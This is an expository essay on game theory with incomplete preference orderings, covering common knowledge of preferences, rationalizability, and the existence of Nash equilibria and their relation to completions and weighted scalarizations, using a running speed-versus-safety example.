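# Partial preference orderings and common knowledge of preferences in games between agents

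## Rankings with gaps, and what it means for them to be common knowledge

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each decision-maker gets depends on what all of them do. A game has four parts: the players, the strategies open to each player, a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies, and a preference relation for each player, which records which outcomes the player holds to be at least as good as which others. Textbooks normally also assume that every player can rank any two outcomes and that the rankings are common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. Either assumption can fail without the other, since everyone may know that a player has no ranking of two particular outcomes, and a player who can rank every outcome may keep the ranking private.

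Two agents, Row and Column, each choose between Fast and Careful. They choose simultaneously, which makes this a game in strategic form as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes it. Row's payoff has two components, speed and then safety, while Column's is a single number.

| | Column: Fast | Column: Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Fast | Row (3, 0), Column 2 | Row (4, 1), Column 1 |
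| Row: Careful | Row (1, 2), Column 0 | Row (1, 2), Column 1 |

Column prefers higher numbers and so can rank all four outcomes. Row wants both speed and safety but has no exchange rate between them, and considers one outcome at least as good as another only if it is at least as fast and at least as safe. Row prefers Fast/Careful (Row's choice is named first) to Fast/Fast, because (4, 1) is higher than (3, 0) on both speed and safety. The two outcomes in which Row is careful give Row the same pair of numbers, so Row considers them equally good. In the other four of the six possible comparisons, one outcome is faster and the other is safer, so Row does not rank them.

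### Preorders, partial orders and complete preferences

The notation x ≿ y means "x is at least as good as y". *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) gives the standard definitions. The relation ≿ is reflexive if x ≿ x for every x, and transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder. A preorder is complete if, for any x and y, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds. It is antisymmetric if x ≿ y and y ≿ x together imply x = y, and an antisymmetric preorder is called a partial order.

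This leaves four possibilities for two different outcomes x and y. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) covers them for players in a game. If x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, the player strictly prefers x, and in the reverse case the player strictly prefers y. If both hold, the player is indifferent and the outcomes tie. If neither holds, the outcomes are incomparable and the preference relation has a gap. A preorder allows both gaps and ties, but completeness rules out gaps and antisymmetry rules out ties. In the diagram, a line leads up from a worse outcome to a better one, and an equals sign marks a tie.

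```
Complete preorder      Partial order        Preorder with
with a tie             with a gap           a tie and a gap

   y = z                 y     z            w = y     z
     |                    \   /                  \   /
     x                      x                      x
```

Many papers write "partial order" when the relation they use is only a preorder. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) moves in one sentence from a theorem about "any partial order" to a conclusion about "any incomplete preference". *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) defines the structures separately, then warns that it will apply the names "by abuse of language". *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) refers to "partially ordered preferences", but the partial order is on a list of goals,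 and the relation it produces on actions is a preorder. In its example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision has top priority. Keeping enough clearance and staying inside the permitted area come below that, with no priority between them. One of the robots has four possible trajectories, whose ordering is the right-hand shape in the diagram. The trajectory that ends in a collision is worse than the other three. Two of the others stay inside the area with the same, insufficient clearance, so they tie. The fourth gains clearance by leaving the area, so it is incomparable to those two.

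Calling a preorder a partial order does little harm when there is a single decision-maker, because one can group tied outcomes and treat each group as one outcome, which turns the preorder into a partial order. In a game it is riskier, because grouping outcomes that are tied for one player can erase a difference that matters to another. Row is indifferent between Careful/Fast and Careful/Careful, but Column gets 0 in one and 1 in the other. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that two similar names refer to different models. In "poset games", two players take turns removing elements from a partially ordered set, and in "partial order games", the order is over the players' decision points and records who depends on whose information.

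### Telling a gap from a tie

A player with a tie or a gap between two outcomes strictly prefers neither, but a small improvement to one outcome breaks a tie and leaves a gap in place. Suppose Row is comparing (1, 2) with (1, 2), which is a tie. If the speed of the first rises to 1.1, Row strictly prefers it. Now suppose Row is comparing (3, 0) with (1, 2), which is a gap. If the speed of the first rises to 3.1, it is better than (3, 0), but it is still faster and less safe than (1, 2), so Row still has no ranking.

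This follows from transitivity. If A and B tie and A+ is strictly better than A, then A+ ≿ A ≿ B, so A+ is at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A ≿ B ≿ A+ would make A at least as good as A+, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is strictly better than A. So A+ is strictly better than B. Someone who thinks neither A nor B is better than the other, but denies that A+ is better than B, must therefore deny that A and B tie.

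The best-known example concerns value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one. Ruth Chang generalized the argument and named it the Small Improvement Argument. The version for preferences is older. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

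Some philosophers reject this conclusion and reply that the two careers do stand in an ordinary ranking, but we don't know what it is. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds between the careers. Chang thinks the careers may be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. These disputes are about value, whereas a preference relation represents only what a player holds. If a player holds that two outcomes are on a par, and so that neither is at least as good as the other, the player's preference relation still has a gap. The first reply is harder to accommodate because it treats a gap in a player's preferences as something the player does not know about them.

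The test also assumes transitivity, so someone determined to keep completeness can give up transitivity instead. This is sometimes the natural reading, for instance when the improvement is too small for the player to notice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact rationality conditions under which a strong and a weak version of the argument reveal incompleteness. It adds that neither version need pose a problem for rational choice; arguably, a problem arises only if the underlying relation is complete.

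### Where the gaps come from

Row's preferences have gaps because Row uses several criteria and has no exchange rate between them, which is the most common source of gaps. The standard economic example is a firm that cares about both profits and sales. A review of Sophie Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) compares one result with profit π and sales s to another with profit π + h and sales s + k. If h and k have opposite signs (hk < 0), the firm may be unable to rank the two. Each criterion alone ranks all the results, and the gaps appear only where the criteria disagree.

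*Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* includes a lemma that any partial order on a finite set of outcomes is the agreement of some collection of complete rankings without ties, and that the collection never needs more rankings than there are outcomes. The middle shape in the diagram needs two, one that puts y first, z second and x last, and one that puts z first, y second and x last. They agree only that x is worst. A similar result covers preorders, using criteria that each sort outcomes into just two classes. The paper concludes that a theory of individual preference ought to admit every preorder, complete or not.

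Rankings can also have gaps because a lawmaker has left priorities open. Lercher and colleagues describe a vessel that, under the international collision rules, must hold its course and speed because a second vessel is overtaking it, but must also turn to starboard to give way to a third. The rules do not establish which duty takes priority. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) reviews further reasons to give up the usual complete ranking, for both people and artificial agents.

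Preferences of this kind can still be represented numerically, using a family of utility functions instead of one. Then x ≿ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the family. For Row, the family can consist of just speed and safety. Under the corresponding unanimity rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every weight, value or probability the agent considers. Suppose Row gives weight w to speed and 1 − w to safety, where 0 < w < 1. Fast/Careful beats Fast/Fast by exactly one point for every w, so the preference is unanimous. Fast/Fast scores 3w and Careful/Fast scores 2 − w, so their ranking depends on w. Fast/Fast leads by 2.25 to 1.25 at w = 3/4, trails by 0.75 to 1.75 at w = 1/4, and ties with Careful/Fast at w = 1/2.

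Fixing a value of w gives a completion of Row's preferences, which is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and every tie and fills the gaps. There are usually many completions. A single utility function cannot show where the gaps were, because it assigns a number to every outcome.

Gaps also change what it can mean to choose well. If Row can choose only between (3, 0) and (1, 2), neither option is best in the sense of being at least as good as everything else on offer. But both are undominated, meaning that Row doesn't strictly prefer any available alternative. The printed formula for undominated outcomes in Kulkarni and colleagues uses the sign for "at least as good" instead of strict preference. Read literally, it would rule out every outcome, because every outcome is at least as good as itself. They clearly intend strict preference, since their verbal definition of equilibrium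 requires that no player can reach a strictly preferred outcome by changing strategy alone.

### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and complete information

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class whose students each know from a private source that the instructor will be late, though each may believe that she is the only one who knows. If a student then says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

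Preferences can be common knowledge, like anything else. Column may know that Row has no exchange rate between speed and safety. For this to be common knowledge, Row must also know that Column knows it, Column must know that Row knows that, and so on. A game has complete information when the players, their options, the outcomes and all the preferences are common knowledge.

Perfect information is a different condition. It requires that every player, when it is her turn, has seen everything that happened before. Poker has complete but not perfect information, at least if everyone is known to be playing to win, because players cannot see each other's cards. Open haggling over a price can have perfect but not complete information, because each side sees every offer but does not know how far the other would go. Row and Column move simultaneously, so they do not have perfect information. Whether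 they have complete information depends on what is common knowledge between them.

### Four cases

Preferences are private when only the player who has them knows them. Row's preferences can be complete or incomplete, and either common knowledge or private, so there are four possible versions of Row.

| | Row's preferences are common knowledge | Row's preferences are private |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Row counts speed and safety equally, and this is common knowledge | Row has a fixed exchange rate, and Column does not know what it is |
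| Incomplete | Row has no exchange rate, and this is common knowledge | Row accepts some trades of speed for safety and has no view on others, and Column does not know which |

The textbook game of complete information belongs at the top left. An auction in which each bidder knows only her own valuation belongs at the top right. The usual tool for analyzing it is John Harsanyi's notion of a type, a full description of a player's preferences, information and beliefs about the others. The games that Bade (2005) studies belong at the bottom left, as does the game of Row and Column when its payoff table is common knowledge.

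People mix up the top-right and bottom-left cells. In both, an observer who asks whether Row would rather have (3, 0) or (1, 2) gets no answer. If Row has a secret exchange rate, Row does rank the two, and Column could in principle find out how. If Row has no exchange rate, Row does not rank the two, and Column already knows this.

Papers use "incomplete" both for preferences that have gaps and for preferences that are only partly known. The abstract of Kulkarni and colleagues describes players who "face incomplete information about their preferences", although the model contains no such uncertainty, because the definition of the game lists both players' preferences, including the gaps. According to *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), voting researchers call a voter's preferences incomplete because the data include only part of them, and the voter may well have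 a full ranking. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) notes that economists use a preorder both for an individual who is undecided and for an outside observer with limited data, so the preorder alone does not show which of the two an author means.

The framework of Lercher and colleagues is an example of the bottom right cell. Every vessel can derive from public rules a partial ranking that binds all the others. Each operator may add private aims and priorities on matters the law doesn't cover, but may not overturn a priority the law sets. The others therefore know only part of a vessel's preferences, and the part they can't see may also have gaps.

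## Why commonly known partial orders give a game of complete information

Complete information is a condition on what the players know about a game, whatever form their preferences take. Battigalli (2026), in *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, for example, requires only that the rules and the preferences be common knowledge, not that a player be able to rank every pair of outcomes.

One can think of Row's preference relation as a list of answers to questions of the form "is x at least as good as y?" With four outcomes there are sixteen such questions, counting the four that compare an outcome with itself. Row answers yes to seven and no to nine. Each of Row's four gaps accounts for two of the noes. If the whole list is common knowledge, Column knows every answer, and the two noes for a gap are as definite as the yes and no for a strict preference.

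It follows that each player has only one possible type. If Row had a secret weight w on speed, there would be a possible Row for every w between 0 and 1. Column would need beliefs about which was the real one, Row would need beliefs about Column's beliefs, and an analyst would usually derive all of these from a prior probability distribution over types. But if it is common knowledge that Row has no exchange rate, there is only one possible Row. Column's preferences are common knowledge too, so if neither player has private information about anything else, each has a single type and no prior over types is needed. Column may still be unsure what Row will do, but that is true in any game with simultaneous moves, including games of complete information.

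The argument requires the gaps in the orderings to be common knowledge too. If Column knows the comparisons Row makes but not that Row makes no others, then for all Column knows, Row privately ranks (3, 0) above (1, 2), and information is incomplete. De Magistris (2022), in *Essays in economic theory*, explicitly makes this stronger assumption by giving each player a preorder and assuming that the game, including the preorders, is common knowledge.

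### One utility function or several

Someone might object that complete information means common knowledge of the players' payoff functions, and that a player with gaps doesn't have one. Standard definitions do often take this form. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, define a game as a list of functions, one per player, that assign a real number to every combination of actions. This already assumes completeness, as a two-line proof shows:

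1. Suppose u assigns a real number to every outcome, and x ≿ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).
2. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), and therefore x ≿ y or y ≿ x.

The preferences in this proof are complete because utilities are real numbers, and the proof doesn't depend on what anyone knows. A family of utility functions, like Row's speed and safety, need not give complete preferences. If we write the family as a single vector of utilities, the second line of the proof fails, because each of two vectors can be larger than the other in some component, as with (3, 0) and (1, 2).

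The two-class criteria mentioned earlier can represent any preorder on a finite set of outcomes in this way. For each outcome z, define a component u_z that equals 1 at x if x ≿ z, and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so no component is lower at x than at y. Conversely, if no component is lower at x than at y, then u_y(x) ≥ u_y(y) = 1, so x ≿ y. A player whose preferences have gaps therefore has a vector-valued payoff function, which can be common knowledge like any other payoff function.

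### What preferences leave open

Column also has to know which actions lead to which outcomes. Knowing that Row prefers (4, 1) to (3, 0) is little help if Column doesn't know which actions produce them. In *Common Certainty of Rationality Revisited*, Morris and Takahashi distinguish three things that game theorists usually assume together as complete information: common certainty of the rule from actions to outcomes, of the players' preferences over outcomes, and of their preferences over outcomes conditional on what the others do. The second can hold without the third. For example, if Row would take Column's caution as a sign that the road is icy, Column might know how Row compares speed and safety in general without knowing how Row would compare them on learning that Column is being careful.

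Column still cannot predict Row's choice. Suppose Row thinks that Column will choose Fast with probability p, and evaluates each action by its average speed and average safety. Fast gives Row (4 − p, 1 − p) and Careful gives (1, 2). Fast is faster and Careful is safer for every p, so both are always undominated. Column's best choice depends on the probability q that Row chooses Fast. Column gets 2q on average from Fast and 1 from Careful, so Column should choose Fast if q is above one half and Careful if it is below. Common knowledge of Row's preferences, and of the fact that Row makes undominated choices, does not determine whether q is above or below one half.

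Ties cause the same difficulty in textbook games, where a player who is indifferent between two actions may take either. The difficulty is more robust with gaps, because both actions would remain undominated even if each of Row's payoff numbers changed by any amount less than half a point.

A definite prediction requires an assumption about how Row chooses between incomparable options, for example that Row habitually takes the safer one. If this habit is common knowledge, Column expects Row to choose Careful and chooses Careful too. The habit is not a preference, since Row still doesn't consider (1, 2) better than (3, 0). The game has complete information with or without the habit.

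### How much knowledge Nash equilibrium requires

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best for that player given the others' strategies. Many theorists assumed that this required common knowledge of the game, including Aumann and Brandenburger, who later withdrew the claim in a joint paper. Aumann had written in 1987 that the analysis would be incoherent without common knowledge of the model, and Brandenburger had taken a similar view with Ken Binmore in 1990.

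Aumann and Brandenburger observe that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know anyone else's payoffs, or that anyone else is rational. In one of their examples, two players are in equilibrium although one thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational.

Players usually don't know each other's choices and have only conjectures, which are probability distributions over what the others will do. In a two-player game, if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the conjectures are mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium when read as mixed strategies, that is, as instructions to choose at random with those probabilities. Common knowledge is not needed. The paper calls the players Rowena and Colin. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must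 be optimal for her given her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational. The same holds with the roles reversed.

With three or more players, payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. A three-player example shows why mutual knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. In equilibrium both choose at random with even odds. A third player, Matt, either takes a sure 2 or bets on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and 0 otherwise. Since the coins match half the time in equilibrium, the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But in the example, Matt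 thinks each coin on its own is equally likely to show heads or tails, yet gives a match a probability of 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him and he accepts. The game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, there is a common prior, and everyone knows everyone's conjectures, yet the conjectures about each player do not form an equilibrium. Adding further finite levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" still does not guarantee one.

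These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can arrive at an equilibrium by accident. They also assume real-valued payoffs, and only some of them carry over unchanged to preferences with gaps. The simple observation still holds. If each player knows the others' choices and makes an undominated choice, nobody can reach a strictly preferred outcome by changing strategy alone, which is what equilibrium means for players with gaps. The two-player theorem doesn't carry over unchanged. Suppose Row can choose (3, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 2), and Column thinks the first two are equally likely and rules out the third. Each of the first two is undominated, so Column's conjecture is compatible with Row's rationality. But the same probabilities, treated as a mixed strategy, give Row (1.5, 1.5) on average, and Row strictly prefers (2, 2).

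### Rationalizable strategies

Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, argue that gaps in preferences make equilibrium a weaker prediction than usual. Suppose Row and Column both choose Fast. By switching to Careful, Row would get (1, 2) instead of (3, 0). Row does not rank these outcomes, so Row has no clear incentive to stay or to switch. The objection therefore shows that Row might not play the equilibrium, but gives no reason to think that Row won't.

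Their alternative is rationalizability, which drops the assumption that players guess each other's strategies correctly. The rationalizable strategies are those that remain possible when the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. In their version, a player has only a set of strategies she thinks the others might use, without probabilities. She rejects a strategy if another would give her a strictly preferred outcome against everything in that set. In a finite game, you can find the rationalizable strategies by deleting every player's rejected strategies, removing them from the other players' sets, and repeating until there are none left to delete. This always leaves each player at least one strategy. In the game of Row and Column, no strategies are deleted, so all four outcomes remain possible.

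Kokkala and colleagues prove that refining preferences, which means filling some gaps while keeping every existing strict preference, never adds a rationalizable strategy. A player who rejects a strategy under the original preferences also rejects it under the refined ones, because the strict preferences that ruled it out remain. Each round of deletion therefore removes at least as much as before. Suppose Row comes to hold that speed deserves a weight of at least 0.6. At w = 0.6, Fast scores 1.8 against Careful's 1.4 if Column is fast, and 2.8 against 1.4 if Column is careful, and higher weights widen the lead. Row rejects Careful, and Column, who can work this out, rejects Careful too. An analyst who writes down only the preferences she is sure of may therefore end up with too many strategies, but will not wrongly exclude one.

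### Two readings of a gap

Row's new view about the weight can be understood in two ways. Row may have had no exchange rate and then partly settled on one, or may have had one all along, and Column has now learned something about it. Kokkala and colleagues say in their introduction that they mean the first, and that the gaps are not just an observer's view of the players. Their formal definition is less strict, allowing that players may be undecided or that "it may not be commonly known which outcomes the players prefer".

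De Magistris compared the two readings in his dissertation and then in a journal article, *Incomplete preferences or incomplete information?* (De Magistris, 2024). On the second reading, the preorder includes only the part of the player's ranking that is common knowledge. The true ranking is a completion of the preorder, and only the player knows which one.

He first shows that, for any given belief about the others, a player's undominated actions are exactly those that would be best under some hidden ranking. If an action is undominated under the preorder, some completion ranks it first. Conversely, if some completion ranks an action first, the preorder ranks nothing strictly above it, because a completion keeps every strict preference. The two readings therefore allow the same choices, and an observer who sees Row choose Careful once can't tell whether Row has no exchange rate or a secret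 one that favors safety.

This agreement extends to rationalizable play. De Magistris defines a version of rationalizability in which players with gaps in their preferences hold probabilistic beliefs about each other's actions. He compares it with belief-free rationalizability, a concept for players who have private information. *Belief-free rationalizability* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) applies that concept to players who each know their own preferences and think the others might have any of the possible ones. According to De Magistris, an action is rationalizable for a player with gaps exactly when it is belief-free rationalizable under at least one utility function that the player might secretly have. He proves a similar match with a concept based on Harsanyi's types, provided one allows every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

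His comparison also casts doubt on a claim by Kokkala and colleagues. They suggest that assigning probabilities to another player's strategies seems to require probabilities over that player's complete preferences, in which case one might as well use Harsanyi's model. But Column can think Row is 60 percent likely to choose Fast, perhaps from watching similar agents, without thinking that Row has a secret exchange rate.

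The match is less general than De Magistris states if the hidden ranking has to come from a weighting of the criteria. Suppose Row can choose (3, 0), (1, 2) or (1.9, 0.9) and cannot randomize. The third option is undominated, since it is safer than the first and faster than the second, but no weighting makes it best. With weight w on speed, it scores 0.9 + w, which is at least the first option's 3w only if w ≤ 0.45, and at least the second option's 2 − w only if w ≥ 0.55. Row may therefore choose the third option if its preferences have gaps, but never if it has a secret weight. De Magistris's statement covers finite games like this one, but his proof relies on mixtures of the available options. If Row can toss a coin between the first two options, their average, (2, 1), is better than the third on both criteria, and the two readings agree again.

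### Where the readings come apart

A hidden ranking and a publicly announced one also lead to different play. De Magistris shows this with a game between Ann, whose preferences are complete, and Bob, who has two criteria. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Bob's payoff on each criterion.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Center | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Up | 2, (2.5, 0) | 1, (1, 2) | 0, (0, 1) |
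| Ann: Middle | 1, (2, 0) | 2, (1, 3) | 1, (0, 4) |
| Ann: Down | 0, (1, 0) | 1, (2, 1) | 2, (0, 3) |

If Bob has no exchange rate, every action is rationalizable, so Ann may choose Down while Bob chooses Left. The same can happen if Bob has a secret weight on his first criterion. Bob chooses Left because his weight is high, and Ann chooses Down because she wrongly thinks it is low and expects Right. But this can't happen if the weight is common knowledge, whatever it is. Left is a sensible choice for Bob only if the weight is at least 4/7, and Right only if it is at most 1/2. If Ann knows the weight is high enough for Left, she can rule out Right, and then she does better with Middle than with Down. So completing the preferences in every possible way, making each completion common knowledge, and collecting the resulting outcomes doesn't always find all the rationalizable ones. Bade proved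 that the same procedure does find every Nash equilibrium.

The two readings give different predictions in several situations, such as when the players know something that a preorder cannot express. Suppose it is common knowledge that Row either ranks a above b above c or has exactly the reverse ranking. The two rankings disagree on every pair, so the only preorder that fits both leaves all three outcomes unranked. If Row's preferences are that preorder, Row might choose b, but a Row with either of the complete rankings would not. De Magistris also points out that a preorder can stand in for private information only if that information concerns the player's own preferences. If Row privately knows how dangerous the road is for both players, no preorder for Row can represent what Column doesn't know.

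Beliefs about the hidden ranking also matter. The match with belief-free rationalizability holds because that concept doesn't restrict those beliefs. Suppose it is common knowledge that Column thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Row puts more than half the weight on speed. Column then expects Row to choose Fast with a probability of at least 0.9, and should choose Fast too. If Row has no exchange rate, there is no hidden weight to have beliefs about, so Column can't have this reason for choosing Fast.

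De Magistris's results concern games in which everyone chooses once. Repeating a game can create further differences between the readings. Suppose Row expects Column to choose Fast and chooses Fast too. If Row has a fixed secret weight on speed, that weight must be at least one half, so Fast is at least as good as Careful for Row whatever Column does. If Column knows what Row expected, Column can then predict that Row will choose Fast in the next round, unless the weight is exactly one half. If Row has no exchange rate, the first choice reveals no weight, and Row may choose Careful next time without any change in preferences.

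## Equilibrium when players cannot rank every outcome

When players cannot rank every outcome, a Nash equilibrium requires only that each player's choice be undominated given what the others choose. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) defines it this way for any preference relation. Requiring each choice to be at least as good as every alternative would be too strict. *Non-Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Sequential Game over Partial Order* (Le Roux, 2006) gives a minimal example, in which one player chooses between two outcomes that she does not rank. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the game has no equilibrium under the stricter condition, even though both choices are undominated.

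Row and Column also have two equilibria in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes. At Fast/Fast, Row gets (3, 0) and could switch to (1, 2), but does not rank the two, and Column would fall from 2 to 1 by switching. At Careful/Careful, Row gets (1, 2) and could switch to (4, 1), but does not rank these either, and Column would fall from 1 to 0 by switching. The other two combinations are not equilibria because Column gains by switching, from 1 to 2 at Fast/Careful and from 0 to 1 at Careful/Fast.

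### Giving Row a weight

Now suppose Row does have an exchange rate, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, and that this is common knowledge. Each of Row's payoffs is then a single number.

| | Column: Fast | Column: Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Fast | Row 3w, Column 2 | Row 3w + 1, Column 1 |
| Row: Careful | Row 2 − w, Column 0 | Row 2 − w, Column 1 |

If Column plays Fast, Row does better with Fast when w is above 1/2. If Column plays Careful, Row does better with Fast when 3w + 1 > 2 − w, which simplifies to w > 1/4.

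| Weight on speed | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Fast/Fast |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | Row chooses Fast with probability 1/2, Column with probability 4w − 1 |
| Below 1/4 | Careful/Careful |

In the middle range of w, Row wants to do the opposite of Column, and Column wants to do the same as Row, so no pure combination satisfies both and they have to randomize. Each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between Fast and Careful. Row plays each action with equal probability, while at w = 0.4, for example, Column plays Fast with probability 0.6. Fast then gives Row 1.2 with probability 0.6 and 2.2 with probability 0.4, an average of 1.6, and Careful gives 1.6 for certain.

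Each of these was already an equilibrium when Row had no exchange rate. This illustrates a general theorem that refining preferences can remove equilibria but never add one. The reason is the same as for rationalizable strategies. If a combination is not an equilibrium, some player strictly prefers to switch, and she still does after the refinement.

A refinement can leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose Row decides only that w lies in the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Careful/Careful is then no longer an equilibrium, because Row does better by switching to Fast at every weight in that range. Fast/Fast is still an equilibrium, because Careful is the better reply at 0.3 but the worse one at 0.6. If Row then settles on w = 0.4, Fast/Fast is no longer an equilibrium either, and only the mixed equilibrium remains. The number of pure-strategy equilibria thus falls from two to one to zero.

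### Every equilibrium belongs to some completion

Sophie Bade proved in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* that a strategy profile is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when it is an equilibrium of at least one of the game's completions. The "if" half follows from the refinement theorem, since a completion is a refinement that ranks every pair of outcomes. The "only if" half is a converse to that theorem.

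For the other half, we start from an equilibrium and construct a completion that supports it. No outcome that a player could reach by switching is strictly better for her than the current one, but she may fail to rank some of these outcomes against it. For each unranked outcome, we add the comparison that the current outcome is at least as good. This could contradict her existing preferences only if a chain of them already made the unranked outcome at least as good as the current one, but then, by transitivity, she would have ranked the two. A standard theorem on extending orders guarantees that we can fill the remaining gaps consistently. In the resulting complete ranking, no switch improves on the current outcome. Doing the same for every other player gives a completed game in which the original combination is an equilibrium.

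Different equilibria can require different completions of Row's preferences. Fast/Fast is an equilibrium only if Row ranks (3, 0) at least as high as (1, 2), and Careful/Careful is an equilibrium only if Row ranks (1, 2) at least as high as (4, 1). No completion satisfies both conditions, because Row would then rank (3, 0) at least as high as (4, 1), but Row strictly prefers (4, 1). An analyst therefore has to check many completions to find every equilibrium.

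### When weights are enough

It would be easier to try only completions that come from weights, as in the table above, and Lloyd Shapley showed that this is enough in an important class of games. His paper *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956) considers two players who compete over amounts of things like ships, men and money, whose relative values nobody knows. One player wants to raise every amount and the other wants to lower them all. Both may randomize, and both treat a random mixture of outcomes as equivalent to the average amount of each thing.

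Shapley defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, no player can switch to a strategy whose payoff is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. This kind fits Row's preferences. In a weak equilibrium, no player can improve every component by switching. If Row had (3, 0) and could switch to (3, 1), staying put could be part of a weak equilibrium but not a strong one.

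The strong equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the numerical games formed by giving positive weights to the components of each player's payoff. For weak equilibria, some of the weights may be zero, though not all. The two players may need different weights. If one cares mostly about ships and the other mostly about men, the numerical game is not zero-sum, even though each component was. If both players have the same weights, the game is zero-sum and has a solution, so equilibria of both kinds always exist. According to the journal version, Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, the two kinds usually differ only at the boundary of the set of equilibria, but there are exceptions.

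The weights come from the set of average payoffs that one player can reach by randomizing while the other's strategy is held fixed. When payoffs have two components, this set is a convex polygon. An undominated point lies on its upper right boundary, so a straight line can touch the polygon there without crossing its interior, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The polygon's straight sides matter for strong equilibria because if the shape were a disc, the line touching its highest point would be horizontal, giving one component zero weight.

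Shapley's players start with a list of components, whereas Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, starts from preferences. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, people rank lotteries by average utility. Aumann develops a counterpart that does not assume people can compare every pair. One of the theorems was false as first published. Aumann (1964), in a correction, showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as speed and safety do for Row, or under stronger versions of an assumption that roughly excludes infinitely large differences in value. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences, including which pairs a person cannot compare, if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms.

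Bade extended the method of weights to games whose strategies are quantities, such as a firm's output. The payoff vector must be concave for the method to find all the equilibria. Roughly, this means that a blend of two strategies gives a player at least the same blend of the two strategies' payoffs in every component. Positive weights lead to equilibria even without concavity, because they preserve every strict preference.

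Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, show that without concavity, an equilibrium can exist that no weights support. In their example, a player can get (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3), given the other player's best strategy. Each choice is undominated, so there are three pure equilibria. But no weights support the first, just as no weight made (1.9, 0.9) the best option for Row. To score at least as high as (3, 6), (4, 4) needs a weight of at least 2/3 on the first component, but to score at least as high as (6, 3), it needs a weight of at most 1/3. On a plot, (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the other two points, so at least one of them scores higher whatever the weights.

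### Doubts about mixed strategies

The equilibrium at (4, 4) disappears when players can randomize, because a coin toss between (3, 6) and (6, 3) averages (4.5, 4.5), which is better on both components. In an ordinary game, a pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players can randomize. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues conclude that the mixed version of a vector game may not be fully coherent with the original. They also prove that, in finite games, the pure equilibria that disappear are exactly those that cannot be found using linear weights.

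In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) uses the same fact to keep only the equilibria in which no mixed strategy would serve a player better than her actual choice. This standard rules out (4, 4) from the start.

The disagreement is over whether the player cares about the average. Over many independent rounds, tossing the coin yields about (4.5, 4.5) per round, so (4, 4) is hard to defend. In a single round, the player ends up with either (3, 6) or (6, 3), and she prefers neither to (4, 4). She has to prefer the toss only if she accepts the axioms that make lotteries equivalent to their averages. The example of Row and Column avoids the issue because Row has only two actions, and no mixture of them beats either one on both speed and safety.

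### Does an equilibrium always exist?

A finite game with criteria like Row's always has an equilibrium if players can randomize. Assigning any positive weights to the criteria produces a numerical game, which has an equilibrium by John Nash's original theorem. This is also an equilibrium of the original game, in which players cannot rank every outcome.

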